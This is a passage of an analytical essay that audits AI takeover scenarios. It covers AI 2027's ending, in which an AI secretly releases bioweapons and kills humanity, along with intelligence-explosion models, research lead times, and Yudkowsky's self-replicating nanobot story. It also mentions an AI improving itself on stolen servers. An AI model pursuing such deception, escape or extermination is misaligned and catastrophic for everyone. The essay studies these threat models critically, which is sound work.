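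The AI Futures Project has since worked through a policy proposal in similar detail. *Introducing Plan A*, on Alexander's blog, describes its plan for an agreement between the United States and China that neither side could cheat on. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all the existing ones, and put all of them in data centres that both could audit. According to the post, controlling the supply is easy because only a few companies can design the chips and only a few factories can make them. Because the post lays out these steps instead of just calling for "a deal with China", a reader can see that the small number of factories helps with controlling new chips but not with finding the ones already sold.

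Detail can also mislead readers by making a story feel more likely, even though each added event is one more thing that might not happen.

### Auditing the end of *AI 2027*

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the robot economy has filled its special economic zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Consensus-1, the joint successor to the American and Chinese AIs, gets permission to expand into areas where people live. For about three months it builds around them, "tiling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels". *AI 2027* then describes the killing of these people in two sentences totalling fewer than sixty words. Consensus-1 decides that the remaining humans are too much of an impediment, releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and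 drones kill the few survivors, such as those in bunkers and submarines.

Worked backwards, the ending needs at least seven things.

| Step, starting from the end | What it needs | Grade | What is lost if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry carries on with no people | Robots that can mine, make chips and repair everything, including each other | Never built | The AI's own survival |
| Drones kill the survivors | The location of every refuge and a way to reach it | Smaller scale | Complete extinction |
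| A weapon infects nearly everyone, then kills on cue | Design, testing, production and two rounds of delivery | Unknown | Sudden extinction |
| Factories and panels cover prairies and ice | Enormous quantities of panels, metal and transport within months | Never built at this speed | The date, and the stated motive |
| Factories turn out a million robots a month | Chips, motors, ore and electricity | Smaller scale | The AI's independence from human workers |
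| An AI designs machines generations ahead of today's | Experiments and prototypes, or a substitute for them | Unknown at this speed | Most of the steps above |
| Governments and rivals let it happen | Trust, money and no hostile AI of similar strength | Smaller scale | Takeover |

Building the million robots a month, or 12 million a year, is more plausible than it sounds. The world's car industry already makes several times as many vehicles, and most robots would weigh much less than a car. Designing a robot that can do the work and supplying enough chips for it would be harder than assembling it.

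The solar panels are a bigger problem. According to *AI 2027*, growth in the story speeds up roughly thirtyfold (about 1.5 orders of magnitude) from an economy that today doubles about every twenty years. The robot economy would then double about every eight months. Between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2030, it would double little more than twice, growing about fivefold.

The ice sheets of Antarctica and Greenland cover about 16 million square kilometres. The world has roughly three terawatts of solar panels, and at 200 watts per square metre they would cover about 15,000 square kilometres. Covering the ice would therefore take about a thousand times as many panels as people have ever installed. That is ten doublings, or more than six years at the story's pace. Covering a tenth of the ice would still take about four and a half years. (Much of Antarctica is also dark in the middle of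 the year, so panels there would have produced nothing for months.)

*AI 2027* suggests that the robot economy might eventually double in a few weeks, as some plants and insects do, or even twice a day, like a new kind of algae spreading across the oceans. If it doubled every two weeks, ten doublings would take less than five months. But the evidence for that speed comes from living things, not from car factories or wartime production. Insects show that physics allows machinery that copies itself in weeks, but nobody has built any. The image of a tiled planet therefore depends on much more speculative technology than the robots of 2028.

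Tiling the ice matters less than it seems to, though, because Consensus-1 could kill people without the panels once it had enough robots to replace those who keep it running. Without the tiling, the story would lose its date and its stated reason for the attack.

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and hard science fiction writer, chose the same ending as the main example of what is wrong with extinction scenarios. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) complains that such scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then "wrap up the omnicide part in two or three vague paragraphs". In Kaveh's view, their writers concentrate on proving that superintelligence is possible and could be misaligned, and assume that it would then have thousands of easy ways to kill everyone. Kaveh objects that they treat the physical world like a computer to hack, as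 if an AI could duplicate global supply chains overnight or prepare a worldwide attack undetected. Kaveh has always thought superintelligence possible, and isn't arguing for faster AI development.

The complaint about vague paragraphs fits the two sentences on the killing. The complaint about overnight supply chains fits *AI 2027* less well, since its robot economy takes about two years and grows in full view, with support from governments and investors, and only the attack is secret. Kaveh also argues that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. The arithmetic on the ice sheets supports this, and a long delay is enough to rule out extinction by 2030 along this route. But it can't support the "Probably Ever" in the title, because that requires an obstacle that more time wouldn't remove.

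The weapon might be such an obstacle. It has to spread through nearly the whole population without anyone noticing, and then the trigger has to reach the same people. The story mentions no trial of either and, apart from the drones, no plan for what Consensus-1 would do if half of humanity survived. By the RAND test, the weapon's success is an implicit and load-bearing assumption. Takeover doesn't depend on the weapon, though, because by 2029 everyone in the story already knows that the AIs would overpower humans if the AIs turned on them.

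Time sometimes helps the AI. Navies build missile submarines so that nobody can find them, and it's not obvious how drones could find them either. But a crew runs out of food after a few months, so Consensus-1 could wait at the harbour.

The AI would have more trouble with its own suppliers. In 2029, a few niche industries where humans "can still add value" sell goods to the robot economy. If any of those goods is essential, the AI cuts off its own supply by killing the people who make them. An AI this careful would presumably check first, but it might find that it had to wait several more years.

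The response of other countries is the weakest part of the scenario. In October 2027 European leaders hold summits to demand a pause in AI development, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. Two years later the rest of the world "watches the buildup in horror", but nobody tries a blockade, sabotage or even a serious threat. Several of these countries have nuclear weapons, though the new missile interceptors in the story may be meant to deal with that. The only reason given for the build-up continuing is that it "seems to have a momentum of its own", which doesn't explain why these countries don't try to stop it.

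The audit leaves five assumptions, most of which have a signpost that an AI would find hard to fake:

1. *Fast invention.* An AI can produce working designs for robots, drones and weapons in months, with few physical trials. A sign of this would be complicated new machines going straight from an AI's design into mass production and working.
2. *New machinery.* Someone builds equipment that can copy itself in weeks. Before that, there should be factories whose machines make most of their own replacements.
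3. *A weapon that reaches everyone.* It works the first time, on nearly the whole population, including people who are hard to reach. There may be no public sign of this before the attack.
4. *Infrastructure without people.* Mines, power stations and chip factories keep running after everyone who worked in them is dead. A chip factory that ran for a year with nobody on site, and no deliveries from human suppliers, would be strong evidence.
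5. *Passive opponents.* Governments, companies and other AIs see the build-up and don't stop it. Governments that exempt AI-run industrial zones from inspection would be moving in this direction.

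## Can greater intelligence produce new technology in months?

Most of *AI 2027* depends on fast invention, and Cotra's 2022 story depends on it even more, since the copies of its AI, Alex, fit decades of innovation into months. Both stories involve two kinds of research. An AI improving its own software can test an idea by running a program, which takes only chips and electricity, but one designing an aircraft or a drug has to wait for someone to make and test it. The evidence for a rapid speed-up is much better for software than for physical technology.

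### The software feedback loop

AI systems that can do AI research could build better AI systems, which would do the research faster. Better algorithms would also let the same chips run more copies of these systems. If each round of improvement makes the next one quicker, the result is called an intelligence explosion.

AI-driven acceleration of AI research could stop if ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, or if the researchers run short of computing power for experiments. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, and adding researchers doesn't make the chips faster.

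Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put both obstacles into one equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, and the left-hand side is the rate at which it improves. F is research effort, which depends on research compute K and labour L, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms mean more copies of the AI, so L grows along with A and creates the feedback loop.

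The outcome depends heavily on how well labour can replace compute inside F, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by choosing their experiments better, and an explosion happens if φ + λ is more than 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort. For example, with σ at 0.5 and equal weight on the two inputs, an infinite number of researchers would get only twice as much done. An explosion would then need φ above 1, meaning ideas get easier to find so quickly that human researchers could have set one off by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

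They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, based on how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. Then they counted large experiments instead of raw compute, since a useful experiment may have to be nearly as big as the company's best model, and those models keep growing. The estimate fell to −0.10, in effect zero, which would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

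Neither figure is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

A more recent model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), omits experiments and focuses on the research tasks that only humans can do. If those tasks are essential, running more copies of an AI helps less and less until the AI becomes capable enough to do them. This is a second possible bottleneck, and a scenario with millions of AI researchers has to overcome both.

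### Evidence from Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) provides better data. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

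The doubling is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check the figure properly, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now all expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, probably, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top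 experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simple extrapolations mostly agree, with dates for such AI between July 2027 and mid-2028, but several use data from the same company, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The need to run experiments seems to be slowing Anthropic's researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster the researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Some progress comes from bigger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises her estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report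 a speedup of about twelve times.

If she is right, researchers who do everything ten times as fast are making progress only twice as fast. That is a severe bottleneck, but the pace of progress would still have doubled, and Cotra warns that naively extrapolating the trend leads to superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a good reason to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute rose in step with labour, it would account for 45% of what METR attributed to AI, and AI's share of the acceleration would fall from 80% to 44%. AI alone would then provide a speed-up of about 1.4 times instead of 1.7. This assumes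 that Anthropic could get the extra compute at a reasonable price, although it also needs chips for training and for its customers.

The same formula shows why access to chips matters in a takeover scenario. To double software progress, researchers need to work twice as fast if compute also doubles, but about 3.5 times as fast if compute stays fixed. OpenBrain in *AI 2027* has investors and a government to buy chips for it. An AI hiding on stolen servers could use only the compute it already had, so Anthropic's speed-up is a poor guide to how quickly such an AI could improve itself.

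### Experiments and lead times

Some sceptics doubt that the supply of clever researchers is what limits science. The number of scientists and papers has grown enormously over the past seventy years, but progress has not obviously accelerated. In many fields, the limit is how much data instruments can collect. Several people have often made the same discovery independently, which suggests that there were enough clever people and that they all needed the same earlier work first.

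New technology also needs precision factories, particular raw materials, repeated testing and tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that workers gain from practice. Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. A chip plant costs billions of dollars, and moving a chip from design to manufacture takes years. Sceptics conclude that a superintelligence would also need years to build something as unfamiliar as a molecular factory. Even a designer with no interest in safety would have to test a weapon that must work the first time.

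These examples probably overstate the minimum lead time, because peacetime military projects wait for budgets and their customers keep changing the requirements. The Manhattan Project produced a nuclear explosion in under three years, from August 1942 to July 1945, starting from physics that was only a few years old. But it employed more than 100,000 people. Over four-fifths of the money went to the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb. Urgency and talent shortened the lead time a great deal, but this also took an industrial effort that an AI would have to obtain.

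The opposite case often begins with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed everything humans knew about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Yudkowsky has used it to argue that an AI need not learn at human speed. Sceptics reply that the day of training followed a much longer period of development, and that Go is unusually well suited to self-play because its rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and every game has a clear result. AlphaZero could therefore produce as much data as it needed by playing, but an AI could not learn how a new alloy behaves that way.

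Defenders of fast progress point out that costs in many industries fall predictably as companies put in more effort. But costs usually fall with the number of units a company has made, so the pattern partly reflects learning by doing and supports the sceptics about as much. Defenders also cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which replaced a great deal of slow laboratory work. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over about half a century. It shows that computation can replace new experiments in a field with a large store of old ones, but a technology that nobody has built would lack such a store.

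AI teams would also think and communicate faster than human teams, so they would sooner reach ideas that depend on earlier ideas. This answers the point about simultaneous discoveries, at least where the missing earlier work was an idea rather than a measurement.

The last reply is harder to dismiss, because intelligence can partly replace experience, and engineers who understand a problem well need fewer attempts. If a dozen inventions would each give an AI a large advantage, it needs only one for which thinking can replace most of the experiments. A scenario can use this argument, but it should name the invention, because assuming that one of them will work still leaves the technological step without an argument.

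### Mathematics and proteins in 2026

Mathematics shares the convenient features of Go, and in 2026 it progressed as fast as anyone had predicted. In November people using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Sable leaves unproved in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. An AI model also helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Problems like that suit AI very well because nearly all the work is thinking.

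Checking even a very long proof can be quick. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math described how dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of a proof about 15,000 pages long. The work required no new measurements.

Protein design is a fairer test for takeover scenarios, because only laboratory work can establish whether a protein proposed by a computer works. In the autumn, OpenAI's general-purpose models designed small proteins meant to bind to particular larger ones, as many medicines do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five target proteins. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarised a report in Nature.

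*Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes a similar experiment that Anthropic had published in August. Claude chose and ran existing specialist design programs by itself, and two outside companies made and tested the designs. Of its 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, and it found working proteins for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. The percentages from the two experiments can't be used to rank the companies that published them, because the targets and methods differed.

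If each design has an independent 11% chance of success, testing 20 gives about a 90% chance of at least one success, and a laboratory can test all 20 at the same time. The failures add expense but hardly any delay. This favours the view that progress will be fast, since the AI replaced much of the trial and error and left a single round of testing.

The advantage shrinks when an invention has many new parts that must work together. If five parts each had a 27% chance of working, all five would work the first time in about one of 700 attempts. An engineer would instead test each part separately and then test combinations, but that takes several rounds, and each has to wait for the last. Binding is also only the start of making a medicine, because a protein that sticks to its target in a dish may do nothing useful in a patient.

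Automated laboratories could shorten each round of experiments. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous work. Other chemists then disputed whether any of the materials were new, because the software had misread some of the measurements. The argument took months, longer than the robots had taken to make the materials.

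### How much time better thinking can save

Faster thinking has limited value by itself if a project also needs long experiments. Suppose, using invented figures, that a project takes 100 weeks, with 20 weeks of thinking and 80 weeks of experiments. An AI that thinks infinitely fast saves only the 20 weeks of thinking, so it finishes 1.25 times as fast. If better thinking also makes half the experiments unnecessary, the AI saves another 40 weeks and finishes 2.5 times as fast.

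Doing 20 years of research in six months requires a 40-fold speed-up. The 100-week project would have to take two and a half weeks, so the experiments would have to take one thirty-second of their original time. The table shows one way to achieve this.

| Change, added to those above it | Weeks left | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Instant thinking | 80 | 1.25 |
| Half the experiments removed | 40 | 2.5 |
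| The rest run four at a time | 10 | 10 |
| Each experiment takes a quarter as long | 2.5 | 40 |

None of these changes is absurd, but the last two face physical limits. Running four experiments at a time requires more laboratories, which take time to set up, and it doesn't work when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. Shortening an experiment is easy if most of the delay comes from a technician being off for the weekend, but very hard if it comes from waiting for cells to grow.

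*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a much more optimistic model, in which research effort is proportional to cognitive labour^0.7 × physical inputs^0.3. The 0.7 comes from US data showing that labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending. On this formula, a thousand times as much cognitive labour with the same physical inputs would produce about 126 times as much research effort, before any allowance for duplicated work or new ideas becoming harder to find. The result differs so much because the formula lets cognitive labour replace physical inputs without limit, whereas the 100-week project allows no replacement until the AI starts removing experiments.

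Spending is also a poor measure of delay. A laboratory culture that takes six weeks to grow costs very little during that time, but researchers still have to wait for the result. The formula may be reasonable for research as a whole over a decade, when people can reorganise their work to take advantage of cheaper intellectual labour, but it is a weak basis for claiming that a particular machine will be ready within months.

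Clymer's timetable for mirror life therefore depends almost entirely on how well molecular simulation can replace experiments. The timetable for robots in *AI 2027* is easier to meet, because many mechanical tests are short. An engineer can find out in an afternoon whether a new robot hand can turn a screwdriver. Finding out whether it will still turn one after five years in a mine takes longer, but running it day and night under heavy loads would give a reasonable idea within months.

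## Could an AI build self-replicating nanomachines?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way to build machines and materials molecule by molecule, using machinery that could also copy itself. If it worked, an AI could skip the years it takes to build factories and robots. It is probably the most disputed step in any takeover scenario, mostly because of a story Eliezer Yudkowsky has told since at least 2008.

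### Proteins by post

In the best-known version, from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a very intelligent AI gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a simple factory, which builds more advanced machines. These build "diamondoid bacteria", which run on sunlight, make copies of themselves out of air, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment.

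Yudkowsky (2008) had told much the same story in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In that version the AI first had to learn how proteins fold, and he imagined it would then need about a week for the rest. He was tentative about the details and thought a mind with thousands of years of thinking time might find a better way. He used the story again in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013) to argue that a superintelligence would not sit in a bank's basement trading stocks for its owners.

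Predicting how proteins fold has become less of an obstacle since then. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could do it, and Yudkowsky remarks in *AGI Ruin* that he hears this less often since AlphaFold. But the proteins in the beaker have to do much more than the AI-designed proteins of 2026, which only had to stick to a target. On the four-grade scale used earlier for the ending of *AI 2027*, the story starts with an easy step, and the steps soon get harder.

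| Step in the story | Grade | What a writer would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| A company makes proteins to order and someone mixes them | People do it today | Why nobody questions the order |
| The proteins assemble into a factory that follows instructions | Physics allows it, since cells contain such factories, but nobody has designed one from scratch | How many new parts come to work together |
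| The protein factory builds machines from a diamond-like material | Nobody knows | The chemistry that leads from one material to the other |
| The machines copy themselves in the open air | Algae do it in water; nobody knows for diamond | How they do delicate chemistry in wind and damp |
| They reach everyone and strike together | Nobody knows | Delivery, as with any weapon |

The move from protein to diamond is the hardest to justify, and Yudkowsky gives it a single clause.

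### Drexler's proposal

The idea for the diamond machines comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who worked out the theory in a 1991 thesis and the book *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists normally make molecules by mixing ingredients under the right conditions and letting them collide at random. Drexler proposed holding reactive molecules in position and pressing them together so that each bond forms in a chosen place, a method called mechanosynthesis.

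The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who tried to put the idea into practice, describes a tool that carries one or more atoms to the surface of the part being built, leaves them there, and goes back for more until the part is complete. Researchers usually assume that this happens in an extremely good vacuum, because stray molecules would react with the tool.

The machinery has to be stiff, because a floppy arm cannot place an atom precisely. This is why supporters of molecular nanotechnology are interested in "diamondoid" materials. Most chemists use that word for a family of small, cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen, but these supporters use it for almost anything as strong and stiff as diamond, including sapphire, which contains no carbon.

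In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares summarise Drexler's work. One of his designs is a set of gears made of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in a molecule of haemoglobin. They say the kind of technology he describes would allow tiny factories that double in number every hour. At that rate, one factory weighing a trillionth of a gram would become about a ton of factories after 60 doublings, or two and a half days.

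Sunlight could power growth of roughly this speed. Making a cube of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre wide from carbon dioxide takes about a ten-millionth of a joule, and full sunlight delivers that much energy to one face of the cube in about two minutes. A machine that captured 3% of it would therefore need about an hour to make its own weight in diamond. (This ignores night-time, and the trouble of collecting carbon from air that contains very little of it.)

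Calculations like these concern finished machines, and engineers can take a very long time to reach a limit that physics allows. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who calculated in 1959 that all the books in the world could fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew the estimate was safe because DNA stores information even more densely. More than sixty years later, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card is several times wider than that cube and holds about one fifty-seventh as much.

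### Ten months on diamond

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked into how far anyone had got with building Drexler's machines. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale. Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in 2021, and titotal found no trace of it in academic work. But scientists had seriously tried to develop diamond mechanosynthesis.

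Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration informally in 2000, and by 2010 it had 25 participants in four countries. They had a plan with four stages:

1. Show that mechanosynthesis works on diamond.
2. Use it to assemble complicated structures under the control of a program.
3. Run enormous numbers of these assembly processes at once.
4. Build a nanofactory that can make many products, including another nanofactory.

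They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. According to titotal, they never managed to put even a few carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and every item on their publication list was theoretical or computational.

One typical paper examined a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The tool is too small to grip and release the atoms, so it has to form a chemical bond with them and then break that bond at the right moment. The researchers calculated that the tool would be stable by itself, but that two of them would fuse if their tips met. Lowering the carbon onto the surface was easy, but pulling the tool away was harder because lifting the carbon back off took less energy than leaving it behind. In simulations, the better of two versions left the carbon in place about one time in five. In a later, more advanced simulation,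 the tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

Even a far better tool would struggle to build a whole machine. Placing the 3,500 atoms in Drexler's gears two at a time would take 1,750 placements. If each placement succeeded 99.9% of the time, only about 17% of the sets of gears would have no errors. The tool would have to detect and correct errors, and a nanofactory would contain far more parts than one set of gears.

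Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised Drexler's ideas in a 2004 debate but thought they deserved a test. He told titotal that ten months of work on diamond, starting in 2008, produced only a few blurred images of the surface. On silicon, researchers can often repair the microscope's tip by pushing it into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Without a clear image, the team couldn't have told whether it had placed an atom correctly. It had more success after moving to silicon, where its results included a tiny switch that it could flip by mechanical force.

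Moriarty also pointed out that researchers had been moving single atoms since 1990, when IBM scientists used a scanning probe microscope to spell out the company's initials in xenon. As of 2023, nobody had used such a microscope to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at that rate of research, if they were possible at all, and thought an AI would be unwise to stake a takeover on them.

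But very little research was done. The Nanofactory Collaboration estimated that its participants contributed time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, or less than $4 million over the decade. The failure is good evidence that the first stage is difficult, but poor evidence about what a large, well-funded project could do. Optimists have a bad record too. titotal quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

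Some work on mechanosynthesis has continued, although titotal called the field "fairly dead". At least two private companies have pursued it, and in 2025 the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing published what the collaboration describes as the first comprehensive account of an experimental route to a nanofactory. That account is still only a plan. Much stronger evidence of progress would be a laboratory that could repeatedly place carbon atoms on diamond in a programmed pattern and show images of the result.

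### Simulation and computing power

An AI might avoid the months Moriarty lost by working out the chemistry on a computer. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that this kind of engineering "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they don't expect the testing to take very long.

titotal disagrees, because the equations that govern electrons are too hard to solve exactly for anything but very small systems. Physicists use approximations instead. The most popular is density functional theory, which keeps track of how densely electrons fill each region of space instead of following every electron. Nobody knows the exact form of one term in its equations, so the answers contain errors that vary from one material to another. The calculations are also slow, and good ones can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. With standard methods, doubling the number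 of atoms takes about eight times as much computing, so a computer a thousand times as powerful could handle only about ten times as many atoms.

The carbon-placing tool worked a fifth of the time in one simulation and every time in another. A superintelligence might spot which simulation was wrong, or invent a better approximation. Otherwise it would need an experiment, which Moriarty's team could not do. Neural networks trained on earlier calculations can be much faster than the calculations themselves, but they tend to copy their errors.

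Some sceptics argue that an AI might need far more computing power than exists to invent molecular machines, and would need molecular machines to build computers that powerful. This would be a serious obstacle if designing even the crudest useful molecular machine took more computing power than exists. But engineers have used each generation of computer chips to design the next, and an AI might work up from crude molecular machines to better ones in the same way. The AI could also wait weeks for a simulation to finish, provided nobody was trying to track it down.

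### The evidence from living cells

Self-copying molecular machines can exist, because every living cell is one. Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite example is algae, which are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Like all cells, algae contain ribosomes, which build proteins by following genetic instructions.

It is less clear whether such machines could be made of diamond. None have evolved, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution misses many good designs. It works by small changes, most of which have to be useful when they first appear. Suppose a feature requires five genes, each carried by a tenth of the population. Only one individual in 100,000 would have all five, so the feature would rarely get a chance to spread. An engineer can put in all five parts at once. This is a good reason to treat the absence of diamond organisms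 as only weak evidence against diamond machines.

It still doesn't explain how anyone would make one. Cells work in water, with flexible parts that change shape as they catch and release other molecules. Drexler's machines have stiff parts, and researchers expect them to work in a vacuum. In Yudkowsky's story, a protein factory working in water has to start this vacuum chemistry, and the finished machines have to continue it while drifting through damp air. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that proteins already help to build harder materials, such as bone and wood. That precedent is promising, but both materials form in water at ordinary temperatures. The ingredients for building diamond atom by atom are much more reactive and would probably damage the proteins that handled them. titotal also asks why a tool would be steadier when held by a wobbling biological robot than by a computer-controlled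 microscope.

An AI could engineer living things, or something close to them, instead of diamond machines. Researchers have folded DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. Clymer's takeover story similarly substitutes mirror life for nanomachines. Of the ways to rescue the threat, this one needs the least new science. But the question is then about biological weapons, which have their own problems of design and delivery, rather than an unknown kind of machine. This approach also loses much of the advantage of Drexler's machines. A machine without stiff parts relies on molecules drifting into place, its reactions sometimes fail, and it needs constant repair, much as a bacterium does.

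### The argument over "static cling"

Yudkowsky often explains the advantage of diamond by saying that weak forces, like static cling, hold flesh together, whereas covalent bonds hold diamond together. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, take a lot of energy to break. Critics objected that this misdescribes proteins. Every protein is a chain of atoms joined by covalent bonds, each roughly as strong as one in diamond. The weak forces mostly hold the folded chain in shape. Heat can unfold some proteins without breaking the chain, and they fold up again when they cool.

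Yudkowsky answered that he knew this and was simplifying for a general audience. He thinks the weak links are what matter when something tears a cell apart. He has a point about cell membranes, which depend on weak attractions between separate molecules.

The critics were right about the chemistry, but correcting the comparison takes only one more sentence. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* comes close to an accurate version. It acknowledges in a note that proteins have covalent backbones, and it attributes diamond's strength mainly to how densely and regularly its bonds are packed. The corrected comparison still supports the claim that a diamond machine could be tougher than a cell. It doesn't show how to build one, and the softness that makes proteins weak also lets them do chemistry that a rigid block of diamond cannot.

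### A minimum, or a prediction?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls this story a "lower-bound model", meaning that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find something at least as effective, and he has never said that events must follow it. *Contra EY*, a critique that appeared a week later, observed that he didn't seem very interested in exactly how the AI would do it. He told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he did not know whether nanomachines would be involved. He and Soares left atomically precise manufacturing out of the Sable story because they think a superintelligence could win without it.

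An AI that cannot build nanomachines might still win some other way, and how far ruling them out should lower an estimate of its chances depends on its other options. But this defence treats nanomachines as a lower bound on what an AI could do, and a lower bound has to be achievable. If nobody could ever build them, an AI's best real option might be much weaker than the story suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that detailed analysis had found bounds that "definitely look like physically attainable" ones, so it is fair to ask whether they are.

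He has since broadened the claim. In a comment on titotal's investigation in November 2023, he said that he now mostly talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to assemble diamond mechanically. Some covalently bonded machine is more likely to be possible than a diamond one. But Drexler's calculations were about stiff, diamond-like structures, and they may not apply to other covalently bonded structures.

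### A million superintelligences

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made the best case against titotal's conclusion in the comments. He agreed that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce these machines within a lifetime, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He argued that people in the 19th century could have predicted aeroplanes without knowing how to build one, so Yudkowsky's failure to guess the right method is very little evidence that no method exists.

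This reply does address feasibility, and Kokotajlo and titotal both gave rough probabilities. Kokotajlo put the chance that a self-copying diamondoid factory is possible in principle at 80%, while titotal put it somewhere between 0 and 10%. They were much closer when any material was allowed. Kokotajlo gave 95% to a programmable factory dramatically more impressive than ordinary life, and titotal gave more than 95% to something self-copying that was at least more impressive than bacteria. Kokotajlo guessed that there was about a 50% chance of seeing some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance that it would be diamondoid. He admitted that he had no good basis for the 50%, and said the same of titotal's figures.

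Kokotajlo justified the 50% by arguing that nobody knows how much research the problem requires. It could take ten times as much as people have done so far, or a million times, and a million superintelligences could cover a good part of that range. The Nanofactory Collaboration's tiny budget helps his case, because ten thousand times as much money would be about $40 billion, roughly the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's prices.

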